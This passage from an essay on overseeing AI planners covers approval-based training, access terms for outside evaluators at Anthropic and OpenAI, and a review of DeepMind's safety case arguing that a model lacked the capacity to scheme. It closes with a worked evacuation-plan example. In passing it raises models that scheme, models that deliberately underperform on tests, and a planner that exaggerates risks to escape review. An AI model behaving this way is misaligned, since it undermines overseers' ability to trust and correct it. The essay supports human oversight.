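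It is hard to say how much the rule would reduce performance in practice. The 99.9 percent result relied on perfect approval, calculated from the intended behavior. Heath replaced it with approval that a program had learned from examples. The best such agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Much of that drop may be due to short training, since he trained the agent for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

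The rule would worsen plans most when the planner reasons much better than its reviewers, since they would understand fewer of its best steps. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time but expected it to matter for much more capable ones. An overseer who adopts the rule for those systems accepts a worse plan in exchange for knowing why each step is there.

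## Settling access, authority and the decision in advance

Most of the checks described so far need something from the planner, such as a data file, a rerun or an answer. An overseer who first asks for these when the plan arrives, with a deadline close, has to bargain for each one. Franklin Miller's team could insist because Cheney had given it a mandate. Before there is any plan, the overseer of an AI planner can settle in writing what the reviewers will see, whether they can change the inputs and rerun the planner, how long they will have, who must answer their objections, and what happens to unresolved objections.

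The nearest working examples are the arrangements that let outsiders assess AI companies. They show how such terms work in practice, although they examine models and companies rather than individual plans. Even the broad pilot in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that four companies used internally, and did not review anything the agents recommended.

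In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access much like an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

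In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI can ask them for redactions and delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found this pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

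### What the reviewers can see

The reviewers of a plan need the planner's data and its full instructions, but every additional reader could leak them. The overseer can show the reviewers everything and restrict what they publish, or show them less and let them publish freely.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic chose to show METR more evidence and allow less of it to be published. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least knew about the gaps.

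A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 because the missing information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a copy by December 11. Byrne recognized the case for not publishing the material but saw no reason why Parliament could not see it in confidence.

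Byrne's distinction is useful for plans too. The public may have to accept a summary, but whoever approves the plan should be able to see everything the reviewers saw. OpenAI has agreed to something similar. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

### Reruns and time

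A right to ask for reruns is weak if the planner's owner can refuse. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks with a handful of OpenAI's models and can run some of its own tests on them. It can request more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, but any test that needed the declined access still won't have been run.

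Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, may have a similar problem. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that these limits could prevent a definitive finding.

The overseer of a planner can instead set the number of reruns in advance and let the reviewers choose what to change in each. The main cost is computing, plus secure machines if the plan is secret. The planner's owner can reasonably cover these costs but should not pay the reviewers. OpenAI, for example, covers such costs for Transluce, which takes no fee from it.

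Reviewers' time is scarcer. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included some fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). That is about 27 person-weeks on one question about one company, and few overseers could spend that much time on every plan. They could instead spend those weeks beforehand studying the planner itself, including its standing instructions and how it behaves on known cases, and then need only hours or days for each plan. The overseer also has to decide when the review period starts. If it starts before the reviewers have the whole file, the planner can use up their time by sending the file late.

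### What outsiders found in a safety case

Reviewers work faster when the planner has set out its argument in a form they can challenge. AI companies seldom do this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that they do not usually make structured safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Google DeepMind came closer in May 2025 with a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

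DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation, and its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to show that this argument failed. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months.

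The reviewers found a serious weakness in the requirement for stealth. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to do so. It cited "threat modelling and examples" in support, but they found no worked examples in the paper and supplied two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

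The Knight Capital loss is below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers used for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, so they don't show how easily a model could do such damage on purpose. But the CrowdStrike case still refutes the assumption as DeepMind worded it, and the reviewers needed only public records to find that case.

The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" in DeepMind's safety case meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. They did not know which teams would use the model or who would supervise them. They could not rule out that the model had deliberately done badly on the tests. They also did not know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a real decision, which may have been too strict for a research paper.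 They praised it as unusually explicit.

The review also came too late to affect any decision about the model. DeepMind's argument covered only the models it tested and their immediate successors within four months, but the review appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case. The reviewers had already found many of the problems when each first read the case alone. With closer contact, the team could have sent it back then and asked for what was missing. A planner's overseer can make it a rule that reviewers read the plan separately, compare notes, and return an incomplete plan at once.

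### Who has to answer, and who decides

Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They therefore spent much of their effort filling in what the company had left out. METR had more help when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists responses to more than two dozen of its questions among its evidence. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to change the report, and published one version of its review from before it took the changes into account and one from after, so anyone can compare the two.

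The overseer has to choose between candid conversation and answers on the record, though Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is meant to allow both. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's staff can talk to OpenAI employees but can publish what they learn only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Requiring confirmation makes the company responsible for the statement, but also lets it keep an awkward remark out of the report, though Apollo can disclose a refusal. Reviewers of a plan could talk freely to the planning staff, then put their objections to one named official who has the power to change the plan and must reply in writing by a set date. This would take up the official's time and probably make the answers more guarded.

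Some objections will remain after the reply. When METR reviewed Anthropic's next risk report, from August, it agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR published this disagreement but could not overrule Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check at all, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. That is right about the power to decide, but it goes too far if publication counts as a check. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to the company's executives and then to the board committee, so the decision also stays inside the company under review.

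An overseer whose approval is required can block a plan, and should decide in advance how to use that power. If an unanswered objection lapses at the deadline, the planner gains by stalling, but if it blocks the whole plan, a reviewer can stop anything by objecting. One compromise is to let an unresolved objection block only the irreversible steps, which are usually the ones worth delaying.

### What official rules cover

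The Pentagon's rules for buying software leave most of these terms open. Lugo and Davis found that its controls on human oversight of AI are scattered across supplementary documents, some of them only advisory. The controls are not built into the documents, such as strategies, that an office must prepare to buy software, so each office has to interpret them for itself. The purchasing rules also don't cover the review of what the software later produces. An office could probably follow the Pentagon's main purchasing rules and still buy a planner without settling who may reject its plans.

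Requiring people to review the output doesn't settle the terms either. American officers were supposed to review every target in Iran, but a duty to review doesn't by itself entitle anyone to see the date of the photograph.

### Three objections to an evacuation plan

Suppose an AI planner has written a plan to evacuate a coastal town of 12,000 people before a storm, and the mayor must approve it. Forecasters expect the roads out of town to flood in 16 hours. The AI's plan moves 1,000 people an hour along the coast road, so it takes 12 hours, and keeps a narrower inland road free for ambulances. The town has an old plan that uses only the inland road and takes 18 hours. Under that plan, about 1,300 people would still be in town when the roads flooded.

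The reviewers have three objections. The first comes from the manager of the bus company, who disputes the plan's assumption that 5 percent of residents, or 600 people, have no car. The plan gives them three buses, each able to carry 200 people before the roads flood. She thinks the figure is 15 percent, or 1,800 people. If she is right, they need nine buses, and the three in the plan would leave 1,200 of them without a seat.

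A traffic engineer doubts the rate of 1,000 people an hour. With a few breakdowns it could fall to 700, and about 800 people would still be in town when the roads flooded. A doctor notices that the plan leaves 60 nursing home residents where they are, because in the time it takes to load them, a bus could move many more people. The mayor's guidance was only to move as many people as possible.

| Decision | What would justify it |
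|---|---|
| Approve | Records confirm the 5 percent and the 1,000 an hour, and the nursing home has its own transport |
| Approve in reversible stages | Nobody can know the traffic rate until cars are moving |
| Rerun with changed inputs | The share without cars is in doubt, or the guidance forgot the nursing home, and a rerun takes ten minutes |
| Reject | Even after a rerun, the plan would do worse than the old one |

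The mayor can combine these decisions. She orders the 3,000 people in the harbor district to leave at once, which fills the coast road for the first three hours. If the storm turns away, they can come home. Police count the people leaving and open the inland road to cars if the rate is closer to 700 an hour. Meanwhile, the planner reruns the rest of the plan with 15 percent of residents lacking cars and a new rule against leaving anyone behind for being slow to move. More data could not have answered the doctor's objection, because the objection is about what the mayor wants.

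Before rejecting the plan, the mayor should compare it with whatever would replace it. If the bus manager and the doctor are both right and the plan isn't changed, it leaves at most 1,260 people in town, slightly fewer than the old plan. Their objections are good reasons to revise the plan, but not to go back to the old one. If roadworks had cut the coast road to 500 people an hour, the plan would leave 4,000 behind, and the mayor should then reject it unless a rerun does better than the old plan. If no storm were coming, rejecting a plan would do less harm, and she could do so just because nobody could explain where its figures came from.

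### When review costs more than the error

A long review could do this town more harm than good. Suppose the mayor holds everyone back for two hours while the reviewers go through the whole plan. There are four hours to spare, so the delay is usually harmless. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the roads flood four hours early, there is the same chance that the delay keeps the last 2,000 people from getting out, which works out to an average of 100 people left in town.

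Now suppose nobody has raised an objection yet. The mayor thinks the plan has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault as large as the one with the buses, and that the review would find half of such faults. On average, the review would get 0.10 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 60 more people out. That is fewer than it would leave behind, so she should approve the plan without it.

The review becomes worth the delay if the chance of such a fault is above about 17 percent. A specific objection from someone who runs the buses could easily raise it that far. Shorter checks are justified at lower chances. A ten-minute rerun leaves about 8 people in town on average, so it is worth doing even if the bus manager has only a 1 percent chance of being right. If the harbor district evacuates while the reviewers work, the review may delay nobody.

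These numbers are invented, and a real mayor would have to estimate them under pressure. She should get the probability of an early flood from the weather service, not the planner, because a planner that exaggerates the danger of waiting can make any review look too risky.
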